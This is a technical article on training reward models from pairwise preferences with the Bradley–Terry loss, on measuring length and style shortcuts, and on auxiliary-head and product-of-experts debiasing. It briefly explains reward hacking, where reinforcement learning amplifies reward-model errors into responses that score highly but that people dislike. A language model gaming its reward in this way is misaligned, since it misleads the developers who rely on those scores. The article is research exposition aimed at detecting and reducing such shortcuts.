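# Bradley–Terry reward models with auxiliary heads: does decorrelation remove shortcut features, and at what cost to genuine preference signal?

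## Fitting a reward model to pairwise preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Language model developers train it on human judgements to give higher scores to responses people prefer. They then use its scores in place of human judgements, because people could not read all the text a language model produces during training. Developers usually fit the reward model by showing it pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, and minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model.

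Scores fitted this way often rise with superficial cues, especially length. One remedy is to give the network a second output, an auxiliary head, to absorb the cue, and to add a penalty that pushes the correlation between the main score and the cue towards zero. Whether this removes the cue's influence, and how much genuine preference signal it also removes, depends on which properties of a score the loss determines.

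### Pairs instead of ratings

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. Rating each response would provide more information, since a choice between two responses yields a single bit, but people are noisier when they rate. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was randomly assigned a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numeric answers into comparisons so that they could judge both versions the same way. Direct comparison was faster and had lower error in all seven tasks. The difference in error was large for distances between cities (17% against 46%) and small for the quality of advertising taglines (29% against 31%). The researchers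 recommend collecting comparisons when the noise is low enough to make up for the lost information.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the method to deep learning. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and just as useful.

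*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, is the main template for language models. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking of K responses gave K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 pairs for nine responses. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a reward model has to learn from inconsistent labels.

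### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed their model to turn the results of paired comparisons into a scale. Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for tournaments in the 1920s, and in 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar one that uses the normal curve. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players giving the chance that one beats the other.

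Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model states that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and the gap equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities.

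The loss follows from maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the recorded choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximising into minimising. For one pair, with y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), this leaves

loss = −log σ(Δ).

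The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the preferred score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected score, so gradient descent pushes the first up and the second down equally strongly.

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 ≈ 0.371. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are −0.310 and +0.310. If the labeler had picked the other response, the gap would be −0.8, the loss would be 1.171, and the derivatives would have magnitude 0.690, more than twice as large. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore produce the largest gradients, whether the model or the label is at fault. The gradient never quite reaches zero, so even when a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores lowers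 the loss further.

### From a language model to a score

Almost all current reward models start from a pretrained language model. Such a network reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, the hidden state. Ordinarily a final layer converts hidden states into predictions of the next token. Reward modellers remove that layer and put in a linear one with a single output. *CRISP* (2026), which trains two models of this kind, gives the formula

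r(x, y) = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state of the last real token, w a vector of learned weights and b a constant. The last token is the natural choice because each hidden state in these networks draws only on the text up to that point, so only the final one covers the complete response.

The standard loss trains only this final output. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven ordinary reward models, which ordered 84% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly at the last token. Halfway through each response, the same models ordered only 48% to 60% correctly, not much better than chance. Reward models vary widely in size. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has 72 billion parameters, all initialized from an existing chat model, and did best after a single pass through the data. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a language model of one billion parameters and trains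 only a network of about a million parameters on top of it.

Substituting the formula into the loss gives the gradient for the linear layer's weights w on one pair, −(1 − σ(Δ))(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. The b terms cancel. Each step therefore moves w towards whatever distinguishes h⁺ from h⁻. If preferred responses tend to be both more accurate and longer, w moves towards both accuracy and length.

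A reward model's architecture has some influence on which cues it relies on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can serve as its own reward model, with no extra layer, if the reward is computed from the probabilities it assigns to responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these implicit reward models with linear-layer ones trained on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models relied more on the specific tokens in a response, and they lost accuracy when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses.

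### What the loss leaves open

Take any function c(x) of the prompt alone and add it to the scores, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Adding a prompt-only offset c(x) to both responses' scores doesn't change the gap between them, so the probability, the loss and the order of the responses also stay the same. In the worked pair, scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.4. Pairwise preference data therefore cannot determine c(x), which may differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality.

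Practitioners run into this problem when they combine scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to use the median score of several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own offsets. They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores near zero. The InstructGPT researchers shifted all scores by a single constant so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but this does not change the differences between prompts.

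Those differences are large in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts for six open reward models, three of them trained on pairs. On one rating set the share was 34% to 64%, while for human ratings of the same responses it was about zero. But the prompt-level part is sometimes informative. On another set, where human ratings did vary by prompt, they subtracted from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. The subtraction made the kept responses worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, although it did not change the order within each prompt.

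### Two uses of the scores

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt from a language model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Adding a constant to all n scores doesn't change which response is returned.

In the second use, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model itself so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from the original ones. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x, y)/β). For two responses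 to one prompt this means

new odds = old odds × exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

Again, only the gap between the two scores matters, because any shared offset cancels. Training can greatly amplify a small gap. With β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against its rival by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.8 multiplies them by about 3,000. Training amplifies an advantage just as much when it comes from an error in the reward model. Researchers call the result reward hacking, where responses score highly but people would not like them.

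### What the model assumes, and when it is needed

Bradley–Terry gives each response a score on a single scale, and the probability that people choose one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is a strong form of transitivity. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model requires that they choose A over C about 84% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the exact condition, which is that the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. People who prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity violate this condition, so no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

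The model also cannot represent ties. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good and counted this as half a choice for each. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. The model puts everything people care about on a single scale, so a safe but unhelpful response gets one number for both qualities.

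In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each response has a fixed value, and that an annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the larger total. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it follows a normal distribution. The paper argues that reward modelling needs neither, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to find the best one, and an ordinary classifier trained to label each response separately as a winner or a loser can do that too. In more than 12,000 runs, judged by best-of-500 selection, the classifiers generally outperformed Bradley–Terry, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

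The experiments used other reward models as annotators and trained small models on fixed text embeddings, so it is unclear how well the ranking holds for fully trained networks. The argument from order also fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, where the formula above uses the size of each reward gap.

### Shortcuts, genuine signal and correlation

A good fit to the labels does not show that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The habit becomes part of the score, and it reverses the order of a pair whenever it favours the worse answer strongly enough to outweigh the difference that careful judgement would find.

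A shortcut feature is a property of responses that predicts the preference labels but is not what the reward should measure. Length is the standard example. If labelers tend to choose the longer response, a model that gives longer responses higher scores will match many of their labels, but it will also score a padded answer above the same answer without the padding.

Genuine preference signal is the part of the score that tracks what people would prefer on reflection. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wall at home, and only one of two replies explains how to check whether the wall is load-bearing. That reply deserves the higher score. The explanation also makes it longer, so some genuine signal correlates with length, the shortcut feature here.

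The usual measure of such a link is Pearson correlation, which is based on covariance. The covariance of score and length is the average, over all responses, of the score's deviation from its mean multiplied by the length's deviation from its mean. It is positive if long responses tend to have high scores and negative if they tend to have low ones. Its size depends on the units, so counting characters instead of words changes it. Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives a number between −1 and 1. It measures only linear relationships.

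The correlation between length and score depends as much on which responses are included as on the formula. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. For the first prompt, a 100-word response scores 1 and a 200-word response scores 0. For the second, a 300-word response scores 3 and a 400-word response scores 2. The longer response to each prompt scores lower, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled correlation over all four responses is +0.6, because the second prompt has both longer responses and higher scores. Subtracting 2 from both of the second prompt's scores lowers the pooled correlation to −0.45 but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, the within-prompt correlation or any best-of-n choice.

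## Measuring how far a reward model relies on a shortcut

### Evidence of shortcuts in labels and scores

In open preference datasets, the longer response wins somewhat more often than the shorter one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often always picking the longer response matches the labels in three of them. This rule matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in a set of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes; and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations whose labels depend on whether the prompt asked a language model for a good response or a bad one.

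The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated length with score within each set of eight. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. A correlation can't be compared directly with a percentage of pairs, but if length and score were jointly normal, a correlation of ρ would give the longer of two responses the higher score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. On that assumption, the three reward models scored the longer response higher about 76%, 69% and 73% of the time, in each case more often than it was preferred in the training labels.

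Part of the explanation is that a reward model, unlike a group of annotators, gives the same answer every time. If length gave a response a small advantage in every comparison, a model that learned only this would match about 56% of the labels but score the longer response higher in every pair. Singhal and colleagues also found that their models learned little besides length with confidence. Over several passes through the training data, the score gap stayed near zero for most pairs. The large gaps mostly favored the longer response, including the great majority of those that favored the rejected response. The share of pairs won by the longer response is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn. When the researchers removed pairs from RLCD until long and short responses won equally often, the new reward model's correlation with length was still 0.62.

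Noisier labels can strengthen the correlation between response length and reward score. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels of a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, and trained reward models on the result. Over 17,104 test responses, the Pearson correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half swapped, the labels carry no information, and the scores bunched near zero. The Pearson correlation fell to 0.15, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, reached 0.39. Wu reports that the correlation grew from 0.16 to 0.39, but this compares a Pearson value with a Spearman one, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is better evidence.

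Label accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model agrees with the recorded preference, was a weak warning sign. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. The result at 50% remains puzzling, because random swapping also removes the labels' bias towards longer responses. Wu pooled responses to thousands of prompts, so some of the correlation may come from differences between prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain how scores compare across prompts.

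### Cues other than length

Length seldom varies independently of other features, and an estimate of one cue's effect by itself includes the effects of others. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted many features together on 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare anonymous responses from two language models. A difference of one standard deviation in variety of vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Fitting bold text without the other features raised its figure to 27.0%, because responses with more bold text also tend to be longer and to have more headings and lists.

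Reward models, like human voters, respond to many cues. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gives higher scores to responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search over 50 pairs scored by an older model, RM-Mistral-7B. The search found six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

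*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for specific biases. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. On questions that a model otherwise got right, it favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

Some of these cues are much easier to measure than others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which covers five style cues, uses the number of characters to measure length and the number of line breaks to measure paragraphs. No such count exists for flattery or invented facts. This is partly why most methods, and most of the evidence about them, concern length.

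### Correlation across prompts and within them

The cheapest measurement is the pooled correlation, which combines two quantities. Write r for the score and ℓ for the length. The covariance of the two is the average covariance within each prompt plus the covariance of the prompts' average scores and average lengths:

Cov(r, ℓ) = average over x of Cov(r, ℓ | x) + Cov(mean of r given x, mean of ℓ given x).

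Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a formula for correlations:

ρ_pooled = √((1 − η_r)(1 − η_ℓ)) · ρ_within + √(η_r · η_ℓ) · ρ_between.

Here η_r is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and η_ℓ is the same share for lengths. The term ρ_within is the correlation between scores and lengths after subtracting each prompt's average from both.

In the earlier example, where the longer response to each of two prompts scored lower, the within-prompt covariance is −25 and the between-prompt covariance is +100. Four fifths of the variance in both length and score is between prompts, so the pooled correlation is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

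A prompt-only offset changes η_r and ρ_between but not the within-prompt covariance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a model's reliance on a feature as that feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation to the reward. They point out that a prompt-only offset changes this coefficient too, even though the offset cancels out in training, and they correct for this with a version centred within each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements showed that the share of variance between prompts can be large in real models.

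Pooled correlation can have the wrong sign. Fein and colleagues found a pooled Spearman correlation of +0.267 between length and score for Skywork-Llama-8B on a general benchmark, which suggests that the model rewards length. They also ran a controlled test on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that ignores length should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred the wordy version to the wrong answer more often than it did the concise version, but several newer models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, did so less often. These newer models penalised wordiness enough to favour some concise wrong answers over wordy correct ones. The two tests used different prompts, so pooling may not explain the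 whole disagreement.

Within-prompt correlation is the better choice because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning compare responses to the same prompt. With 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, the five models had an average within-prompt correlation with length of 0.10 in absolute value. The correlation should be averaged over many prompts, since one computed from eight responses has a standard error of about 0.38 when the true value is zero. Averaging can also hide opposite effects, as when a model scores long responses higher on essay prompts and short ones higher on factual questions.

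Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A score that depends only on length, rising by 0.001 for every hundred words, has a correlation of 1 with length. The slope of score on length, computed within prompts, measures the size. With β = 0.1, a slope of 0.2 per hundred words means that training multiplies the odds of a response over its rival by about 7.4 for every hundred extra words, while a slope of 0.001 multiplies them by 1.01.

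Neither number shows why longer responses score higher, since the longest answer to a question may also be the most complete.

### Accuracy split by which response is longer

Labels provide some information about quality, and splitting the test pairs by length makes use of it. Let λ be the share of pairs in which the labelers chose the longer response. Let A_L be the model's label accuracy on those pairs and A_S its label accuracy on the pairs where they chose the shorter one. The model scores the longer response higher when it agrees with a longer choice or disagrees with a shorter one. It therefore does so in a share of pairs equal to

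λ · A_L + (1 − λ) · (1 − A_S).

A length-neutral score, in the sense used here, favours the longer response in half of the pairs. Setting the expression equal to 1/2 and rearranging gives

λ · (A_L − 1/2) = (1 − λ) · (A_S − 1/2).

The two brackets must have the same sign, so a length-neutral model that agrees with the labels at least as often as chance has an accuracy of at least 50% in both groups. If the labelers tend to prefer longer responses, λ is greater than 1/2, and A_S must be further above 50% than A_L. With λ = 0.6, A_S is 1.5 times as far above 50% as A_L.

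Suppose the longer response is better in exactly half of 1,000 pairs. Labelers pick the better response 80% of the time when it is longer, but only 60% of the time when it is shorter. They therefore choose the longer response in 400 + 200 = 600 pairs. A score that always favours the better response agrees with 400 of those 600 choices (67%) and 300 of the other 400 (75%). It is more accurate when the chosen response is shorter because labelers who lean towards length pick a short response mainly when it is clearly better. A score based only on length would be 100% accurate when the chosen response is longer and 0% accurate when it is shorter.

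A reward model that looks accurate overall can fail this test badly. Suppose labelers choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and the model is 90% accurate on those pairs and 40% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it favours the longer response in 78% of pairs.

The target of one half is right only if longer responses are better half of the time. If they are better in 600 of the 1,000 pairs, and labelers behave as before, a score that always favours the better response has an accuracy of 75% where the chosen response is longer and 67% where it is shorter. The score then looks biased towards length, although it depends only on quality. The split also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, and a model that overrates length on some topics and underrates it on others can pass. To rule out quality as the explanation, a test needs pairs whose correct order does not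 depend on the labelers' taste for length.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such pairs, with 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct response and an incorrect one, which may, for example, contain a planted factual error or code that fails its tests. The benchmark measures gold accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by a standard free of the shortcut. GPT-4o wrote both responses for most prompts, so a reward model cannot succeed on those prompts by recognising which response came from a stronger language model.

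Each response comes in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which the benchmark groups into three splits.

| Right response | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response detailed, with Markdown |
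|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy split, the right response has the richer style, so a model that rewards style gains accuracy. In the Hard split, the wrong response has the richer style, so the same model loses accuracy. A model that ignores style should do about equally well on all three splits.

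Almost no model did in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, 70.1%, but it scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the Hard split in mathematics it scored 28.4%. The largest model tested, Nemotron-340B-Reward, had nearly the same average but scored 56.1% on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, used as an implicit reward model, showed the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. The problem remains for models trained on ordinary preference data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B that scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

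The gap between Easy and Hard measures the combined effect of several differences. The concise responses are summaries, so they leave out content. In chat, the average correct response shrinks from 351 tokens to 40. Most Hard comparisons therefore pair a short, correct summary with a much fuller answer that contains a mistake. The model should still prefer the summary, but if it picks the fuller answer, it may be giving too much weight to information rather than to length itself.

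Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, so comparing the plain and Markdown versions should isolate the effect of formatting. In the safety category, however, the correct responses fell from 385 tokens to 172, far more than removing formatting marks could account for. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of language models trained with the same reward models, but with so few models the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

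### Rewriting a response to change one feature

The most direct approach is to change the feature in a given response, keep everything else the same, and see how the score moves. Averaged over many responses, this difference is the feature's causal effect on the score:

effect = average of [R(x, y with the feature) − R(x, y without it)].

No response exists both with and without the shortcut feature, so researchers ask a language model to write the missing version. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that the rewriting model also changes other things, which can distort the estimate of the feature's effect. In one test, they added spelling mistakes only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a review's score. But when they asked GPT-4o to make a review begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and one review's score rose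 from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score.

To solve this, they ask the language model to change the feature and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. In the example, GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again but left the spelling correct, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero for this review. The average estimate also stayed near zero no matter how many spelling mistakes the researchers added.

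The same correction can change the result for length. In one of their examples, a casual answer about video game controls scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, it scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but only 0.007 if the two rewrites are compared. This suggests that most of the first figure came from tidier prose.

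Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average under two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must follow the same pattern in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must correct spelling as often when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. Second, the effect of these changes on the score must add to the effect of the feature, with no interaction between them. Neither assumption is easy to check, and the researchers judge the quality of the rewrites by reading them.

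When they applied the method to leading reward models of 2024, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement. Yet one of the models they tested, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Easy split and 43.3% on Hard. These results can both be correct, because RM-Bench varies content and formatting together with length. The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues uses single rewrites, so the wordier answers may differ from the concise ones in more than length.

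To make an answer longer in such an experiment, a language model has to add something, such as an example, a caveat or a restatement. The estimated effect of length therefore depends on what this particular model tends to add when given this instruction.

### When a dependence on length is justified

Even a perfect estimate of length's effect would not show that length is a shortcut, because people may want what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality an evaluator sees in a response has two parts. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the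 text is given the prompt.

They tested the idea with GPT-4 as the judge, comparing ordinary GPT-4 responses with altered ones on 805 instructions. Repeating a response three times added no information, and the repeated responses won less than half of their comparisons. Responses that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details contained a similar amount of information and also lost. When the researchers asked for detailed answers without other restrictions, these beat ordinary answers, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. GPT-4's preference for longer responses therefore depended on their content.

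This supports the proposed split but does not establish it. The researchers assume that quality is the sum of the two parts, and entropy does not separate useful from useless information. Text pasted three times is also an obvious defect, so a judge that rejects it might still reward subtle padding. In one of their examples, GPT-4 voted for a wordy answer where people preferred a concise one. The researchers studied a general language model acting as a judge, and a trained reward model may behave differently.

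The distinction still affects what a developer should try to remove. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Under this definition, length may be spurious if the list includes the amount of relevant information, but otherwise it is a proxy for that information and counts as a relevant feature. They add that preference data alone cannot fully determine which features cause the true reward. Zilinskas and colleagues make the same point about human votes, warning that adjusting for length can remove useful evidence of quality.

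Controlled rewriting can help to distinguish a reward model that relies on length from one that responds to content. The experimenter makes two longer versions of a response, one padded with sentences that repeat what it already contains and the other extended by the same number of words of relevant, correct information. If the model scores the padded version above the original, it is using length, or something closely tied to it, as a shortcut. If only the informative version scores above the original, the model is responding to content, even though its scores may still correlate with length within every prompt.

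## Adding an auxiliary head to absorb the shortcut

A developer who finds that a reward model rewards padding can try to correct this with the existing labels by giving the shortcut its own output, which is cheaper than collecting better labels. During training, the model adds this output to its main score and uses the sum to predict the labels. If the extra output accounts for the labelers' preference for long answers, training puts less pressure on the main score to reflect it. After training, the developer discards the extra output.

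The idea is older than language reward models. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to systems that answer questions about pictures. In their training data, "tennis" was the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport", so a system could often be right without using the picture. They first trained a model that received only the question type, then trained a second model in combination with it and used the second alone. This raised accuracy by 12 points on a test set with different common answers.

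### ODIN's two heads

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both outputs into a single reward model. They started from a language model with seven billion parameters and gave its final layer two linear heads, which read the same hidden state h:

r_Q = w_Q · h (the quality head) and r_L = w_L · h (the length head).

The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it is

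loss = −log σ( [r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺)] − [r_Q(x, y⁻) + r_L(x, y⁻)] ).

Additional loss terms increase the length head's correlation with token count, push the quality head's towards zero, and keep the two heads' weight vectors nearly perpendicular.

Setting w_Q = 0 satisfies these terms. The quality head then gives every response the same score, so its scores don't vary with length, and a zero vector counts as perpendicular to any other. The length head would have to fit the labels alone. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as w = g · v/‖v‖, a size g times a direction. If g is fixed at a positive value, the vector can't shrink to zero. If the network learns g, as in the original form of the technique, it still can. Even a vector of full size may point in a direction in which responses to the same prompt hardly differ. The signs of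 a collapsed quality head are therefore a very small spread of scores within each prompt and label accuracy near 50%.

After training, only the quality head supplies the reward. The loss fitted the sum of the two heads' scores, so the logistic function of a gap between two quality scores is no longer the model's estimate of how often people would choose the first response. If the length head accounted for half of a typical gap, reinforcement learning with the quality head alone will push the language model about half as hard at the same β. A fair comparison with an ordinary reward model has to correct for this difference in scale.

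*ODIN* suggests that two heads should have better capacity than one. In fact, two summed linear heads represent exactly the same functions as a single head, because

w_Q · h + w_L · h = (w_Q + w_L) · h.

A single head with weights w_Q + w_L gives each response the same total score as the two heads combined. The second head can affect which solution training finds, but it doesn't let the model represent any new total-score functions.

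### Why the labels cannot decide the split

The same equation shows a more serious problem. Take any vector u, add it to the quality head's weights and subtract it from the length head's:

(w_Q + u) · h + (w_L − u) · h = w_Q · h + w_L · h.

The sum doesn't change for any response, so neither does the loss. In the worked pair from earlier, the preferred response led by 0.8 and the loss was 0.371. The quality head could contribute all of this gap, or 0.3 with the length head contributing 0.5, or −0.4 with the length head contributing 1.2. The loss is 0.371 each time, but in the last case the quality head alone ranks the rejected response first. No number of preference pairs can determine the split, which in statistical terms is not identified.

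Without the extra terms, both weight vectors would receive the same gradient, since both heads take the same hidden states as input and the loss depends only on the sum of their outputs. Plain gradient descent would therefore change both vectors by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them would stay at its random starting value. If the starting values are small, each head would end up with about half of the total reward. Discarding the length head would then roughly halve the scores but leave their order almost unchanged, with the length bias intact.

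Separating quality from length therefore depends on the extra terms. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can't separate such factors without supervision or built-in assumptions. They supervise the length head with a measurable target and leave only the quality head unsupervised, so it gets whatever remains.

Statisticians have met the same difficulty in models that add a simple linear term to a neural network. *deepregression* (2021) gives a toy example with 1,000 data points, in which y equals 2x plus noise, and both the linear term and the network receive x. The network can fit any share of the slope of 2. In a biomechanical application with real data, *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) found that the network had captured almost all of the linear effect. The usual solution is to remove from the network's output everything that a linear function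 of x could produce. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear part unique, but only by a convention that assigns the linear term all the variation that both parts could explain. Applied to length, the same convention would count useful content as length wherever the two rise together.

Adding annotators does not solve the problem if they share the bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) divides each annotator's bias into an average part and a personal deviation. It proves that the average part is a function of the prompt and response, so a reward can contain it like any other preference. Only the deviations don't fit into a single reward. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves a similar result for notes that reviewers rate according to both quality and ideology. If two notes differ in both respects, another set of quality and ideology values produces the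 same ratings but reverses which note is higher in quality. Identifying the neutral reviewers therefore requires information beyond the ratings.

### A separate model for the bias

Clark and colleagues combine two models as a product of experts. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the combined prediction is proportional to the product of the two. For a choice between two responses, this multiplies the odds. If one model gives odds of 3 to 1 and the other 2 to 1, the combined odds are 6 to 1. Since score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds, multiplying the odds adds the gaps. A product of two Bradley–Terry models therefore has the same loss as ODIN's two heads, and the same ambiguity if both models are free to learn anything.

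Clark and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training the bias model first and then freezing it. With the bias model's part of the sum fixed, the labels determine the main model's part. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models together, but the bias model takes only the shortcut features as input. It also has its own loss, which does not update the layers it shares with the main model.

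The bias model changes how much the main model learns from each pair. If the main model scores both responses equally, it receives a gradient of magnitude 0.5 when trained alone. With the bias model added, the magnitude falls to 0.18 if the bias model scores the recorded choice 1.5 higher than the other response, and rises to 0.82 if it scores the recorded choice 1.5 lower. The main model therefore learns most from pairs where the shortcut predicts the wrong choice, such as those where the labeler chose the shorter response.

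Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to reward models. They paired a main model of seven billion parameters with a bias model of 560 million, which had a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input. Small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns, and noise obscures the meaning of a text more than its length. They trained both models together on the preference labels and used only the main one afterwards.

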